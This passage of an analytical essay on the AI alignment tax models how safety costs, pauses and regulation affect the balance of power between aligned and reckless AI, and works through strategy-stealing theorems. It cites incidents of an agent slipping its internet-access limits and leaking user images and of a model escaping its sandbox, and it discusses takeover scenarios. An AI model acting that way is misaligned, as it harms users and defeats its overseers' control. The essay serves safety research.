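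*Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, a summary of the same research, suggests that discounts for developers who pass a safety audit would probably work much better than unconditional ones, because developers would have to do the safety work to get the discount. The original model can't be used to test this idea. It also has only one round of decisions, and nobody can drop out of the race.

### Concentrating the tax on dangerous tasks

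Developers might be more willing to pay the alignment tax if they could limit expensive safety measures to the tasks that need them. *Can the Safety Tax Be Highly Concentrated?* (Gooen, 2026) proposes reserving specialised, heavily vetted agents for the less than 1 percent of tasks that could lead to catastrophe. If a fraction *f* of the work costs *m* times as much as usual, the total cost rises by a fraction *f*(*m* − 1). For example, making 0.1 percent of the work 100 times as expensive adds 9.9 percent to the total.

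That figure assumes that tasks are sorted perfectly. Suppose 0.1 percent of tasks are dangerous, and a filter catches all of them but also flags 1 percent of the harmless ones. About 1.1 percent of the work then gets the expensive treatment, and the total cost rises by 109 percent. Dangerous tasks may also be larger than average. If they use 1 percent of the computing power, the tax is 99 percent even with a perfect filter.

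Gooen proposes addressing the sorting problem partly by redesigning the work. Companies give a few trusted employees access to the bank account and make everyone else send requests, and they could handle dangerous AI tasks the same way. He concedes that the plan would fail if risk were spread widely across tasks, though he doesn't expect that.

A recent incident suggests that safety restrictions may have to cover ordinary tasks as well as those that look dangerous. 凤凰网's *Anthropic之后，OpenAI也呼吁给AI发展“踩刹车”* (2026), a Chinese account of reporting by TechCrunch, describes an OpenAI agent that was training on a search task. It found a gap in the limits on its internet access and used public chatbot services, which leaked users' images. A filter that checked only the assigned task would probably have let the search task through. Restricting what every agent can reach might have prevented the leak,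 but it would add to the alignment tax on all tasks.

The average tax can also be misleading, because the tax may be much higher on some tasks than on others. Designing the next AI system and defending against attack are among the tasks that most need time-consuming checks, and a contest between superintelligences could depend on these same tasks. An aligned side with a 10 percent tax overall might be far slower than its reckless rivals at this work.

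### What developers pay on their own

The leading companies already pay some of the tax voluntarily. Drawing on more than two dozen sources, Mills reported for Axios that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believe their companies can safely release their strongest internal models. These models are far more powerful than the public ones, and staff have found them difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests. Some insiders think the problem is fixable, while others want the companies to stop training new models.

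A company that withholds a model loses sales, but its research need not slow. If staff use the model to build its successor, the company keeps much of its advantage in the race. The public avoids the risks of release but still faces those of internal use. Anthropic acknowledged this to Mills, saying that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe".

A lab bears the alignment tax more directly when it pauses the research itself. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported in August that OpenAI had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. OpenAI later said that it had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September, and that this put it at a real competitive disadvantage. *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026)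 reports that Anthropic has delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks.

Anthropic has also given an unusually clear indication of how much less alignment tax a company will accept alone than when its competitors must accept it too. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) quotes the company's promise not to use a new frontier model for capability research during the first 14 days after training. Amodei wants a law that would make every frontier developer wait perhaps 60 to 90 days at first. The voluntary wait is 16 to 23 percent as long as the one he proposes for everybody. It covers only capability research, so it gives safety research a short head start, the reverse of the order Cotton-Barratt fears.

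Häggström considers the promise hopelessly inadequate. He calculates that if six more generations of models lead to a system beyond human control, the waits will add up to 84 days. Waits of 60 to 90 days would add up to 360 to 540 days. He thinks a company on course to destroy the world should stop, regardless of what its competitors do. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) rejects a halt as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build the technology first.

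OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, similarly told staff that the company could not give up its competitive position while waiting for others to coordinate, according to 虎嗅网's *奥特曼内部讲话曝光* (2026), a Chinese account of reporting by The Information.

### Rules that make everyone pay

If all developers have to accept the alignment tax, none falls behind the others by doing so. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, used this argument in November when they called for shared safety standards, but did not explain how anyone would enforce them. Amodei's proposals for legislation go further and would require testing, outside evaluators embedded in the companies, and limits on how fast AI may improve itself.

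A limit also needs a measure that developers can't easily get around. In *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, Stanciuc (2026) reports that Jakub Pachocki suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Pachocki admits that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and doesn't capture some of the gains from step-by-step reasoning. A developer could therefore stay below a perplexity limit and still make its system more capable.

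Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects to letting the industry regulate itself and points out that Anthropic was leading the race when Amodei proposed to slow it. An equal delay for everyone tends to preserve the leader's position. This is a good reason for governments to write the rules, but it doesn't show that a delay would be a mistake.

The British government is trying to get states to agree on such rules. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), Andy Burnham proposes a "Manchester Compact" for Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies. Under its four guardrails, people could tell when AI is going wrong and step in; developers would disclose risks and report incidents quickly; independent experts could check how developers manage those risks; and AI would serve the public and stay out of the hands of bad actors.

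Independent checks would matter most for the tax, because a developer is more likely to accept it if it can see that its competitors do too. But the guardrails set no minimum for safety spending or delay. The AI Security Institute plans to publish more detailed standards before the next G20 meeting. Britain will seek this agreement before introducing its own dedicated AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek account of Politico's reporting, lists American reservations, Chinese ambitions and pressure from technology companies among the obstacles to an agreement.

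Even if every major developer obeyed a safety agreement, it would not cover everyone. When a company publishes a model's weights, as Moonshot did with Kimi, others can retrain the model to remove its safeguards without paying for any safety work.

### How payment sets the reckless share

The contest rule in the race model gives a rough idea of how much these gaps matter. Suppose ten developers have equal budgets, and performance grows with the square root of the computing power spent on it. Some developers divide their budgets between performance and safety, while the others spend everything on performance. If we treat each developer's share of total performance as its share of power, the careful developers begin with the following shares between them:

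| Careful developers | 10% of budget on safety | 50% of budget on safety | 90% of budget on safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 10 | 29% | 23% | 12% |
| 6 of 10 | 59% | 51% | 32% |
| 9 of 10 | 90% | 86% | 74% |

In Cotton-Barratt's terms, the three levels of spending are taxes of 11, 100 and 900 percent. Nine developers paying the highest tax begin with a larger share than six paying the lowest, so persuading more developers to pay can matter more than lowering the tax. But a lower tax also makes developers easier to persuade.

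The table overstates the aligned share because it counts every careful developer's system as aligned. If each system has an 80 percent chance of being aligned, the expected aligned share with nine developers who spend half their budgets on safety falls from 86 percent to 69 percent. The systems that fail add to the reckless share, even though their developers bore the full alignment tax.

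## How a small handicap grows or fades

If nine in ten developers build carefully, aligned systems could begin with most of the world's power. An alignment tax that slows their growth can turn that large majority into a small minority, but a one-time tax may hardly matter.

### A tax on growth

Consider a peaceful contest in which each side reinvests everything it has. A side's power, *K*, is its computing power, factories, money and anything else that helps it expand. While the reckless side doubles its power *n* times, the aligned side grows at only (1 − *t*) times that rate, where *t* is the alignment tax. If the ratio of aligned to reckless power starts at *R*, it falls to

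*R* × 2⁻ⁿᵗ.

The model is only an illustration. It leaves out war, theft and bargaining, and it holds the tax constant, although Cotton-Barratt expects the tax to peak and then fall.

If the two sides start equal and the reckless side's power doubles ten times, a 5 percent tax leaves the aligned side with about 41 percent of all power. A 30 percent tax leaves it with about 11 percent, even though its own power has grown 128-fold, because its rival's has grown 1,024-fold.

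How high a tax the aligned side can afford depends on how small a share it can accept at the end. If *r* is the lowest acceptable final ratio, the highest affordable tax is

*t* = log₂(*R*/*r*) / *n*.

| Aligned share at start | Share to keep | Highest tax, 10 doublings | Highest tax, 20 doublings | Highest tax, 100 doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 50% | 32% | 16% | 3.2% |
| 90% | 10% | 63% | 32% | 6.3% |
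| 50% | 10% | 32% | 16% | 3.2% |
| 50% | 1% | 66% | 33% | 6.6% |

Starting with 90 percent instead of half helps the aligned side as much as accepting a final share of 10 percent instead of half. If it has to keep its entire starting share, any tax is too much.

The formula depends on the number of doublings, not the number of years, and physics limits how many doublings are possible. People use about 20 trillion watts and the Sun gives off roughly 4 × 10²⁶ watts, so energy use could double about 44 times before it reached the Sun's whole output. Over those 44 doublings, an aligned side that began with 90 percent of the total could still hold half if its tax stayed below about 7 percent.

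*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimated in 2025 that the best models were improving as if their training compute grew more than 30-fold a year, or nearly five doublings. Power stations and factories grow far more slowly, so a side's overall power would not keep pace with its software.

### Losses that do not compound

If alignment instead reduces the aligned side's power by a tenth just once, and both sides then grow at the same rate, the handicap neither grows nor fades. From an equal start, the aligned side's share of their combined power drops to 47 percent and stays there, however many doublings follow.

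A delay leaves the aligned side further behind when growth is fast. If it starts six months late and power doubles every year, it is behind by a factor of 1.4. If power doubles every three months, the factor is 4, and if it doubles every month, the factor is 64. The gap widens whenever growth speeds up, even though the delay is still six months.

Repeated delays act like a tax on growth. Anthropic has promised a 14-day wait before capability research. If that wait stopped all growth, and power otherwise doubled every three months, one wait would put the company behind by a factor of about 1.1, and six waits, one for each of six generations of models, by a factor of 1.9.

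Careful builders therefore have a reason to prefer safety work that they can finish. A large research programme that produces a reusable method delays them once, while checks that slow every later round of research cause delays that compound, even if each one seems small.

### Diminishing and increasing returns

So far, we have assumed that a side with twice the power gains twice as much each year. The true gain may be smaller, because larger projects can run out of good opportunities, or larger, because they can discover better ways to grow. Suppose the reckless side's yearly gain is proportional to *K*ᵖ, and the aligned side's is (1 − *t*) times what a reckless side of the same size would gain.

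When *p* is below 1, growth gets harder as a side gets larger. The ratio of aligned to reckless power then settles at

(1 − *t*)^(1/(1 − *p*)).

With a 10 percent tax, the ratio settles at 0.81 if *p* is 0.5, which gives the aligned side 45 percent of the total. If *p* is 0.9, the ratio settles at 0.35, which gives it 26 percent. Because a small handicap leads to a fixed gap, the two sides can coexist indefinitely in this version of the model.

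The formula no longer contains the starting ratio, so a large early lead fades too. When *p* is 0.5, an aligned side that began with 90 percent would also drift down to 45 percent. This treats all the aligned systems as one block. If nine aligned systems instead grow separately alongside one reckless system, each approaches 0.81 of the reckless system's size, and together they keep 88 percent.

At *p* = 1, the ratio shrinks exponentially, as in the first table. When *p* is above 1, the growth rate rises with size, so a leader pulls far ahead of everyone else. The equation then reaches infinity on a particular date, so it can describe only a limited period.

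Either side can become the runaway leader. The aligned side wins if the ratio of its starting power to the reckless side's is above (1 − *t*)^(−1/(*p* − 1)). For *p* = 1.5, it needs to start with more than 55 percent of all power if the tax is 10 percent, and more than 67 percent if the tax is 30 percent. Increasing returns would therefore favor an aligned side with a large enough majority, but the result would be an aligned singleton, not coexistence.

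### When a lead becomes decisive

In the growth model, the weaker side merely shrinks, but a decisive strategic advantage would let the stronger side end the contest. Sotala's *Decisive Strategic Advantage without a Hard Takeoff (part 1)* (2016) quotes Bostrom's definition of such an advantage as a lead, in technology or otherwise, big enough to take over the world.

Bostrom's argument for expecting such an advantage depends on takeoff speed, usually defined as the time from AGI to superintelligence. If that transition takes days or weeks, the first project will probably finish before any other has begun. If it takes years or decades, several projects may go through it at the same time. Ajeya Cotra (2026), in *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, finds both "AGI" and "superintelligence" hard to pin down. She prefers to ask how much faster physical technology would advance once AI did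 all of its scientists' intellectual work. Her measure is better for assessing the balance of power, because a lead in software has to become a lead in weapons, energy or persuasion before it can decide who holds power.

A slow takeoff might still let one side dominate. In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Kokotajlo (2019) thought it plausible that a 30-year technological lead was enough to dominate the world during the industrial era. If AI brings a similar transformation 10 to 100 times faster, a lead of 0.3 to 3 years might be enough, and leads of that length are fairly common in technology today.

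Kokotajlo was answering people who expected growth to spread among many projects through trade and theft. They thought the runners-up would be only slightly weaker than the leader, and that coalitions would form against it. He replied that secrets would be easier to keep than during the Industrial Revolution, when spies had decades to steal from a whole economy. This time, one company might need to guard its ideas for only a few years or months.

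He later explained in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* that his argument had confused a lead measured in ideas with a lead measured in time. A project that is 30 ideas ahead leads by three years if its rival finds 10 ideas a year, but by less than four months if its rival finds 100.

If every project keeps all its ideas secret, the lead in time stays the same. Kokotajlo compares the projects to identical cars accelerating onto a motorway, where the distance between them grows but the second car remains three seconds behind. If 90 percent of the leader's new ideas come from public discoveries, most of the acceleration comes from sources that speed up both projects equally. The lead then grows slightly in ideas but shrinks greatly in time. Keeping a three-year lead through the takeoff would be almost as hard as extending a lead from three years to thirty during the twentieth century.

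Kokotajlo still thought a single corporation that did 30 percent of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably be able to gain a decisive advantage. Christiano found such an advantage plausible for a major nation but not for a company. Kokotajlo suggested they had been talking past each other, since he pictured a company taking over its government through lobbying and activism rather than war.

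### How leaks and trade limit a lead

We can add leaks to the growth model. Suppose reckless power doubles *m* times a year and copying closes the gap between the sides at a yearly rate *c*. If we measure the gap in doublings, the tax *t* widens it by *mt* a year and copying narrows it by *c* times its size, so the gap settles at *mt*/*c* doublings.

Suppose the tax is 10 percent and copying closes the gap at a rate of 50 percent a year. If power doubles once a year, the gap settles at 0.2 doublings and the aligned side keeps 47 percent of the total power. If power doubles every month and copying stays at the same rate, the gap settles at 2.4 doublings and the aligned side keeps 16 percent. Copying has to speed up along with growth to protect the aligned side's share.

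A commenter on Kokotajlo's review expected that spying, leaks and defections would not become much faster when research does, because they depend partly on people and institutions. Kokotajlo agreed that this would matter but was unsure whether it would outweigh the automatic shrinking of leads. Physical assets are a further difficulty, because someone who steals a design still needs a factory to make it.

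If the leader sells its best technology, its rivals can use and study it, but if it refuses, it loses income and a competitor that does sell may overtake it. The notes on the debate in *Soft-hard takeoff* attribute to Christiano the related argument that the runners-up will have AI almost as capable as the leader's and so can fight back fairly effectively.

The size of the lead needed for a takeover is also uncertain. Another suggestion in the comments on Kokotajlo's review was that an AI with more than half of the world's economic output could probably take over by military force alone. That share was meant as an upper limit, since cleverer methods might need less. If this estimate is right, an aligned side that has fallen below half may already depend on its rival's restraint or on defences that favour the weaker side.

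Kokotajlo notes that a faction with a decisive advantage may be too cautious or too ethical to use it. If their principals object to conquest, aligned systems may be more likely to hold back than reckless ones. The reckless side would then be more likely to end up ruling the world, even if both sides had equal chances of gaining the advantage.

### Whether AI research is compounding

The best evidence on whether *p* might exceed 1 comes from laboratories that use AI to build better AI. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, reports that Claude led about 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese account of the figures, adds that the share was below 1 percent in February. Claude was at least a collaborator in more than 90 percent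 of the work in August, but did none of it without human involvement. A Claude model did the rating, which is a reason for caution.

From August to October, METR spent eleven weeks examining whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's progress. In November, its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* concluded that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the central estimate at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models reduced the estimate to 1.4. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the current acceleration.

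Readers can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". If that information is as valuable as this suggests, more of the leader's progress comes from its own work and less from the outside push that Kokotajlo compares to wind. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided computing power between capabilities and safety, so the assessment doesn't show how large the company's alignment tax is.

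In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) uses data from inside Google and OpenAI to argue that models can handle only much shorter tasks in real research than benchmarks suggest. At OpenAI, the length of tasks that models complete 80 percent of the time also grew much more slowly from June to October than benchmark trends predicted.

The companies' figures don't contradict each other, because Anthropic counted the share of work Claude leads, while the other two measured the length of task AI can finish. But a real difference in pace would matter a great deal. If two laboratories started level and one advanced at 1.9 times the old rate while the other stayed at the old rate, the slower one would be almost eleven months behind after a year.

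Even a doubled pace of progress doesn't prove that returns are increasing. Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) estimates how much extra research labour the doubling implies. Part of progress comes from using more computing power, which hasn't accelerated, so algorithms have to improve 2 to 3 times as fast. Finding better algorithms takes experiments as well as labour, and if the two matter equally, labour has to grow by the square of that speed-up, a factor of 4 to 9. Easy ideas also run out sooner, which brings her rough estimate to a factor of 10.

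Cotra's arithmetic also implies that some alignment taxes slow progress less than they first appear to. Suppose safety checks reduce a side's research labour by 30 percent but don't affect its experiments. If labour and experiments have equal weight, that side finds better algorithms about 16 percent more slowly, since √0.7 is about 0.84. A 30 percent cut to experiments alone would have a similar effect, and both cuts together would slow the side by the full 30 percent.

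In *Updates from METR report* (2026), Tom Davidson asks whether the feedback would keep accelerating if computing power stayed fixed. He divides it into three links: better AI supplies more research labour, more labour increases total research effort, and more effort produces better AI. The METR findings raised his estimate of every link, especially the first. They are also evidence against the prediction by some economists that a shortage of computing power would prevent even the present speed-up. But a shortage could still slow progress later, and he thinks the outcome "could go either way". Even without sustained acceleration, he expects full automation to make AI progress 2 to 3 times faster.

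Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, reports that Ege Erdil sees about a 20 percent chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 that produces AIs more competent than any human expert. Kokotajlo puts it above 50 percent. Because forecasters disagree, a plan for coexistence should work whether *p* is above or below 1.

### How far apart the competitors are

The leading laboratories have similar scores on public tests. In late September 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reported that the Google model scored 53 on its intelligence index, the same as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and one point more than GPT-6.1 Sol. Google's previous model in a comparable size class had scored 30 about seven months earlier, which suggests that a laboratory can still recover from a large deficit.

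The tie looks less even when cost is included. GPT-6 Astra cost $3.26 per task, Gemini 4 Argon $1.99 at a temporary discount, and GPT-6.1 Sol about $0.74. For the same money, a side using Sol could do more than four times as many tasks as one using Astra, with almost the same score.

Models with downloadable weights, such as Moonshot's Kimi, are some months behind the best closed models. The protection this lag gives against copies stripped of their safeguards depends on the speed of progress. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the "time horizon" of the best models doubled every four months in METR's original measurements. A model's time horizon is how long skilled humans take to do tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. At that rate, a model six months behind would have a time horizon about a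 third as long.

The doubling time is fairly reliable. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in the human completion times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation. The horizons were less reliable, and a systematic error in the human times could shift them by a factor of 2.3.

Doubling an AI's time horizon isn't the same as doubling its power, though. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Gregory Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no existing measure of AI ability has equal steps like those on a thermometer. Lewis accepts that benchmarks can usually rank models, but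 we can't get the *K* in a growth equation from a ranking.

Tests also favour work that a computer can mark. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress mainly in programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to verify. Models have improved more slowly at tasks that require judgement. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), included some of these tasks. When models had to design new AI evaluations, METR's staff found none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America.

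Inside companies, AI can perform far better on tests than on real work. The benchmark extrapolation that Naam used for September gave a task length of 26.7 hours at an 80 percent success rate. That was 133 times OpenAI's internal estimate of about 12 minutes and 177 times Google's estimate of about 9 minutes. Naam acknowledges objections, including that some of the internal tasks may have been impossible and that Anthropic may be far ahead of both companies.

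Public scores can also hide a lead, since they leave out the companies' stronger internal models. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Peter Wildeford's rough guess that companies run their AIs with 10,000 times as much computing power as ordinary users. Even if two laboratories had equally good models, one would be far ahead if it could run ten times as many copies, or had the factories to build what those copies designed.

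## The argument that aligned systems can copy any winning strategy

The growth models in effect give each side one strategy, reinvesting everything it has. A superintelligence would have many others, such as cornering a market or inventing a new weapon, and nobody can list them all in advance. *The strategy-stealing assumption* (Christiano, 2019) offers a way to think about the contest without listing them.

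Suppose unaligned AI controls 1 percent of the world's resources and humans control the other 99 percent. The humans could divide into 99 groups, each with as much as the AI has. If each group is also as good as the AI at gaining influence, the AI and the 99 groups should all expect to end up with the same amount, so humans as a whole should expect to keep 99 percent.

This argument depends on what Christiano calls the strategy-stealing assumption. It says that for any plan an unaligned AI could use to shape the distant future, a group of humans with similar resources has a similar plan that would gain them about as much flexible influence. Influence is flexible if its holder can decide later how to use it. Humans need this flexibility because they don't yet know what they want in the long run, whereas an AI that wants only paperclips already knows its goal.

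The term "strategy-stealing" comes from game theory. In some two-player games where an extra move never hurts, the second player can't have a strategy that guarantees a win. If one existed, the first player could make any opening move and then use the same strategy, and both players would win, which is impossible. Because the same strategy is available to both players, neither has to watch and imitate the other.

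*A Rough Perspective on Strategy Stealing* illustrates the argument with a hedge fund that has a million dollars and accidentally gives $100,000 of it to a competitor. The fund can split the remaining $900,000 among nine smaller funds that each invest as the competitor does. It should then keep about 90 percent of the combined wealth, however clever the competitor's method is.

### Taylor's theorem

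Christiano took the idea of splitting the majority from the researcher Jessica Taylor, who had proved a theorem about it. Her theorem concerns unit-sum games, in which the players' shares always add up to one. Each of *n* players chooses an action *a*, and player *i* receives a share

*s*ᵢ(*x*, *a*₁, …, *a*ₙ),

which is never negative. The variable *x* stands for unknown facts about the environment. The game is symmetric if relabelling the players only relabels their shares, so that what a player gets depends on what everyone does and never on who the player is. If each player stands for an equal unit of resources, a coalition with 99 percent of the resources has 99 percent of the players.

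A coalition's policy is a probability distribution over the combined actions of its members. Suppose a coalition has at least (*k* − 1)/*k* of the players, for some whole number *k* above 1. Taylor proved that for any policies the other players adopt, the coalition has a policy that secures at least (*k* − 1)/*k* of the expected shares, whatever *x* turns out to be.

Christiano's example uses *k* = 100. Of 1,000 players, the AI controls 10 and humans control 990. The AI might send all ten of its players to one mine with probability 0.3 and spread them over ten mines with probability 0.7. The humans form 99 groups of ten, and each group makes its own independent random choice with the same probabilities. All 100 groups behave the same way, so by symmetry they have equal expected shares, 1 percent for the AI and 99 percent for the humans combined.

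The general proof works the same way. If the majority has at least (*k* − 1)/*k* of the players, the minority has at most 1/*k*, so the majority can form *k* − 1 groups of the minority's size that copy its strategy. Any players left over can do as they like. The minority and the groups copying it have equal expected shares, and these *k* shares can't add up to more than one, so the minority's expected share is at most 1/*k*.

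### What the proof needs

Symmetry is a strong condition, because in reality the best action depends on a player's position. If the AI plans to mine the nearest asteroid, a human group on the other side of the solar system can't simply head for the same one. It has to copy the rule "mine whatever is nearest". Taylor acknowledged this problem and said it was not obvious how to infer such a rule from a rival's policy.

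Assuming a constant total rules out both destruction and wealth creation. Christiano thinks this is roughly right over the very long run, because what people can eventually achieve depends mostly on distant stars that nobody can yet influence. Present decisions might speed up or slow down space colonisation by decades, which is very little compared with astronomical events that take billions of years. He makes an exception for extinction. If players can destroy the total, the matching groups still have equal prospects, but those prospects may be dreadful. If 100 groups independently carry out a plan with a 1 percent risk of destroying everything, there is only a 37 percent chance that anything survives.

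The majority also has to know the minority's policy, though not which action that policy randomly selects. Von Neumann's minimax theorem, a standard result in game theory, relaxes this condition. If the number of possible actions is finite and the majority knows *x*, it has one policy that secures the same share whatever the minority does, so it doesn't need to spy on the minority. A rival that knows something about the environment that the majority doesn't is harder to match, because copying its usual behaviour wouldn't give the majority the knowledge that made that behaviour work.

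Taylor also considered that a small coalition may find it easier to spy on a large one than the reverse, so a plan that relied on 990 players sharing a secret would be fragile. Her proof requires only the ten members of each group to coordinate in secret, just as the AI's own ten players must.

Finally, the coalition needs a majority, and its guarantee rises in steps as the coalition grows. With 65 percent of the players, the largest usable *k* is 2, so the theorem guarantees only half of the shares. With 74 percent, it guarantees two thirds.

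A commenter on Taylor's result showed that no better proof could guarantee 65 percent of the shares to a coalition with 65 percent of the players. A game with five players illustrates why. Each player has one coin and names either red or blue. Everyone in the larger group gives up their coin, and the smaller group divides those coins equally. If all five name the same colour, nothing happens.

Suppose two of the players form a team and always name different colours. If the other three all name blue, the one player on red collects four coins, and the team ends up with all five. If the three split between the colours, three players lose their coins to the other two, one of whom is on the team. Each winner then has two and a half coins, so the team has half the coins and the other three players have the other half. The other three, who make up three fifths of the players, can therefore get at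 most half the coins, even if they know exactly what the team will do.

This happens because the majority can't divide evenly into teams of two. It can copy the team once, but the odd player left over always loses. In the same way, with ten colours and 29 players, a team of ten can hold the other 19, nearly two thirds of the total, to half the shares.

### Why an aligned minority has no guarantee

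The theorem guarantees nothing to aligned systems that hold less than half of all resources, and Taylor proved that no theorem could. In her example, every player names a number from 1 to *k*, and the players who named the most popular number divide everything equally. A majority coalition can pick a number at random and have all its members name it, so each outsider has only a 1 in *k* chance of guessing it. If there are 1,000 numbers and the aligned side has 49 of 100 players, it can expect less than 0.1% of the total.

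In this game, the minority knows the majority's strategy and could also pick a random number and name it in unison, but this would be useless because the strategy only works for the larger side. Christiano makes the same point with the everyday example of people preferring to work with those who share their values. A majority can copy this practice from a minority and gain as much from it, but a minority that copies it from a majority gains less.

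How well an aligned minority can do by copying depends largely on whether the reckless systems act together. Suppose aligned systems have 30 percent of the resources and seven reckless systems have 10 percent each. If the seven act independently and use the same policy, the aligned side can split into three groups that copy that policy, and by symmetry it can expect to end up with 30 percent. If the seven form a coalition, the aligned side could lose almost everything. An aligned minority therefore needs its rivals to stay divided, or needs to win some of them over.

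### Sorting the ways the assumption can fail

Christiano lists eleven ways the assumption could fail. Most of them break one of Taylor's conditions or one of two further conditions that her model takes for granted: that no player ever defects to another side, and that everyone cares only about the final share.

| Possible failure | Condition it mainly breaks | Christiano's assessment |
|---|---|---|
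| People can build smart AI but can't align it | Symmetry | The most important failure |
| Values drift from one generation to the next | Fixed sides | Important in the past, but not a great worry |
| Institutions pursue goals of their own | Symmetry | Real, but less serious than AI alignment |
| Humans are physically fragile | Symmetry | Defence is possible, at a cost |
| Manipulating people redirects the AI that serves them | Symmetry | Defence is easier, but people may not accept the isolation |
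| Some values are easier to spread by persuasion | Fixed sides | More important than fragility |
| Minorities can use threats in bargaining | Constant total | No firm view, possibly serious |
| Some agents don't mind risking destruction | Constant total | Probably minor |
| Some agents coordinate more easily | Symmetry | Probably minor |
| Influence may run through simulated civilisations | None clearly | Strange, but no obvious failure |
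| People also want things other than future influence | Only the share matters | Probably minor, with low confidence |

Some of these could go in more than one row of conditions. In the comments on Christiano's post, Lukas Finnveden sorted the list into three overlapping groups: goals that are inherently easier to gather influence for, non-zero-sum games, and things humans want other than long-term influence. He put human fragility in both the first and third groups.

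The remedies that could work depend on which condition fails. In *Can goodness compete?*, a talk from July 2025, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguishes failures of strategy-stealing from contests that leave everybody worse off. Two sides in an arms race would both prefer smaller arsenals, so each has a reason to seek an agreement. If one side has values that make it easier to compete, it gains from the contest and has no such reason. The other side would have to offer it something or force it to stop.

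### When alignment itself is the obstacle

The first way Christiano says the argument can fail is also the most direct. Suppose people know how to build very capable AI, but every such system ends up trying to fill the universe with paperclips. Building one is then an excellent strategy for someone who wants paperclips, but nobody with other goals can copy it. Humans might own 99 percent of the world's computers and still have no safe way to use them as effectively as the AI uses its 1 percent.

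The alignment tax is a partial version of this failure. Suppose alignment works but makes each unit of the aligned side's resources worth only (1 − *t*) as much as a unit of its rival's. The theorem then offers the aligned side something only if its share of the resources is at least

1/(2 − *t*).

With a tax of 10 percent, an aligned system needs about 53 percent of all resources to match a reckless one. It needs about 59 percent with a tax of 30 percent, and 91 percent with a tax of 90 percent. These figures apply to a constant handicap; if the tax slowed growth instead, the required share would rise with every doubling.

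An AI that is faithful to its principal can also break symmetry if it serves some goals better than others. *Operationalizing compatibility with strategy stealing* (2020) describes a system that sincerely tries to do whatever Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, asks. He wants Google to make money, and presumably also wants his family to be safe and the world to be in a good state. Profit is easier to measure than the state of the world, so current training methods would probably produce a system that is much better at making money than at improving the world. Pichai might still give it a lot of power because it earns so much, or because competitors are doing the same with theirs, and his other goals would gradually lose out to profit.

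The post also proposes a way to measure this imbalance. If all possible actions are ranked by how well they serve a goal, *q* is the smallest fraction such that the AI does at least as well as a random choice from the best *q* of them. The AI's optimisation power for that goal is −log₂ *q* bits. For example, an AI with 20 bits for profit does as well as a random choice from about the best millionth of actions for profit. If it has 10 bits for public welfare, it does only as well as a random choice from about the best thousandth for welfare. A training method is compatible with strategy-stealing if the AIs it produces have a similar number of bits for all the goals people might want to give them.

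The measure depends on how one weights the possible actions, and nobody could calculate it for a real superintelligence. But it captures a weakness that the tests of reasoning models miss. A model could do as well at mathematics and coding after safety training as before, and still be much worse at pursuing what its principals care about than at pursuing a simple numerical goal.

### Institutions with goals of their own

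Companies and governments can have a similar problem without any misaligned AI. If effective organisations are easier to build around some values than others, those values have a lasting advantage. Christiano's example is a society that ends up pursuing generalised versions of short-term metrics, because large groups of people work much better when they pursue these. He says "generalised" because a group that cared only about this quarter's figures would eventually lose to one that planned ahead.

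He is less worried about institutions than about AI because he thinks institutions are bad at pursuing their own interests. A company with 10,000 staff may be far more capable than any one person, but it depends on an alliance with its employees and shareholders, and most of its influence goes into their wages and dividends. When it behaves badly, it is usually because influential people want the money. A bureaucracy may drift further from what any person wants, but it is much worse than a company at acquiring resources and defending itself. A market is even worse at both and relies on the people who profit from it to protect it.

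This reassurance depends partly on institutions needing people. If AI systems did all of a company's work, it would have no employees whose support it had to keep, and its shareholders might understand little of what it did. An institution could then defend its own goals far better than the ones Christiano describes, even if each AI in it did its assigned job faithfully. He expected institutions to remain weaker than humans over the medium term, but that forecast seems less reliable for a world run largely by superintelligences.

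### Can an AI that defers to people copy a subtle plan?

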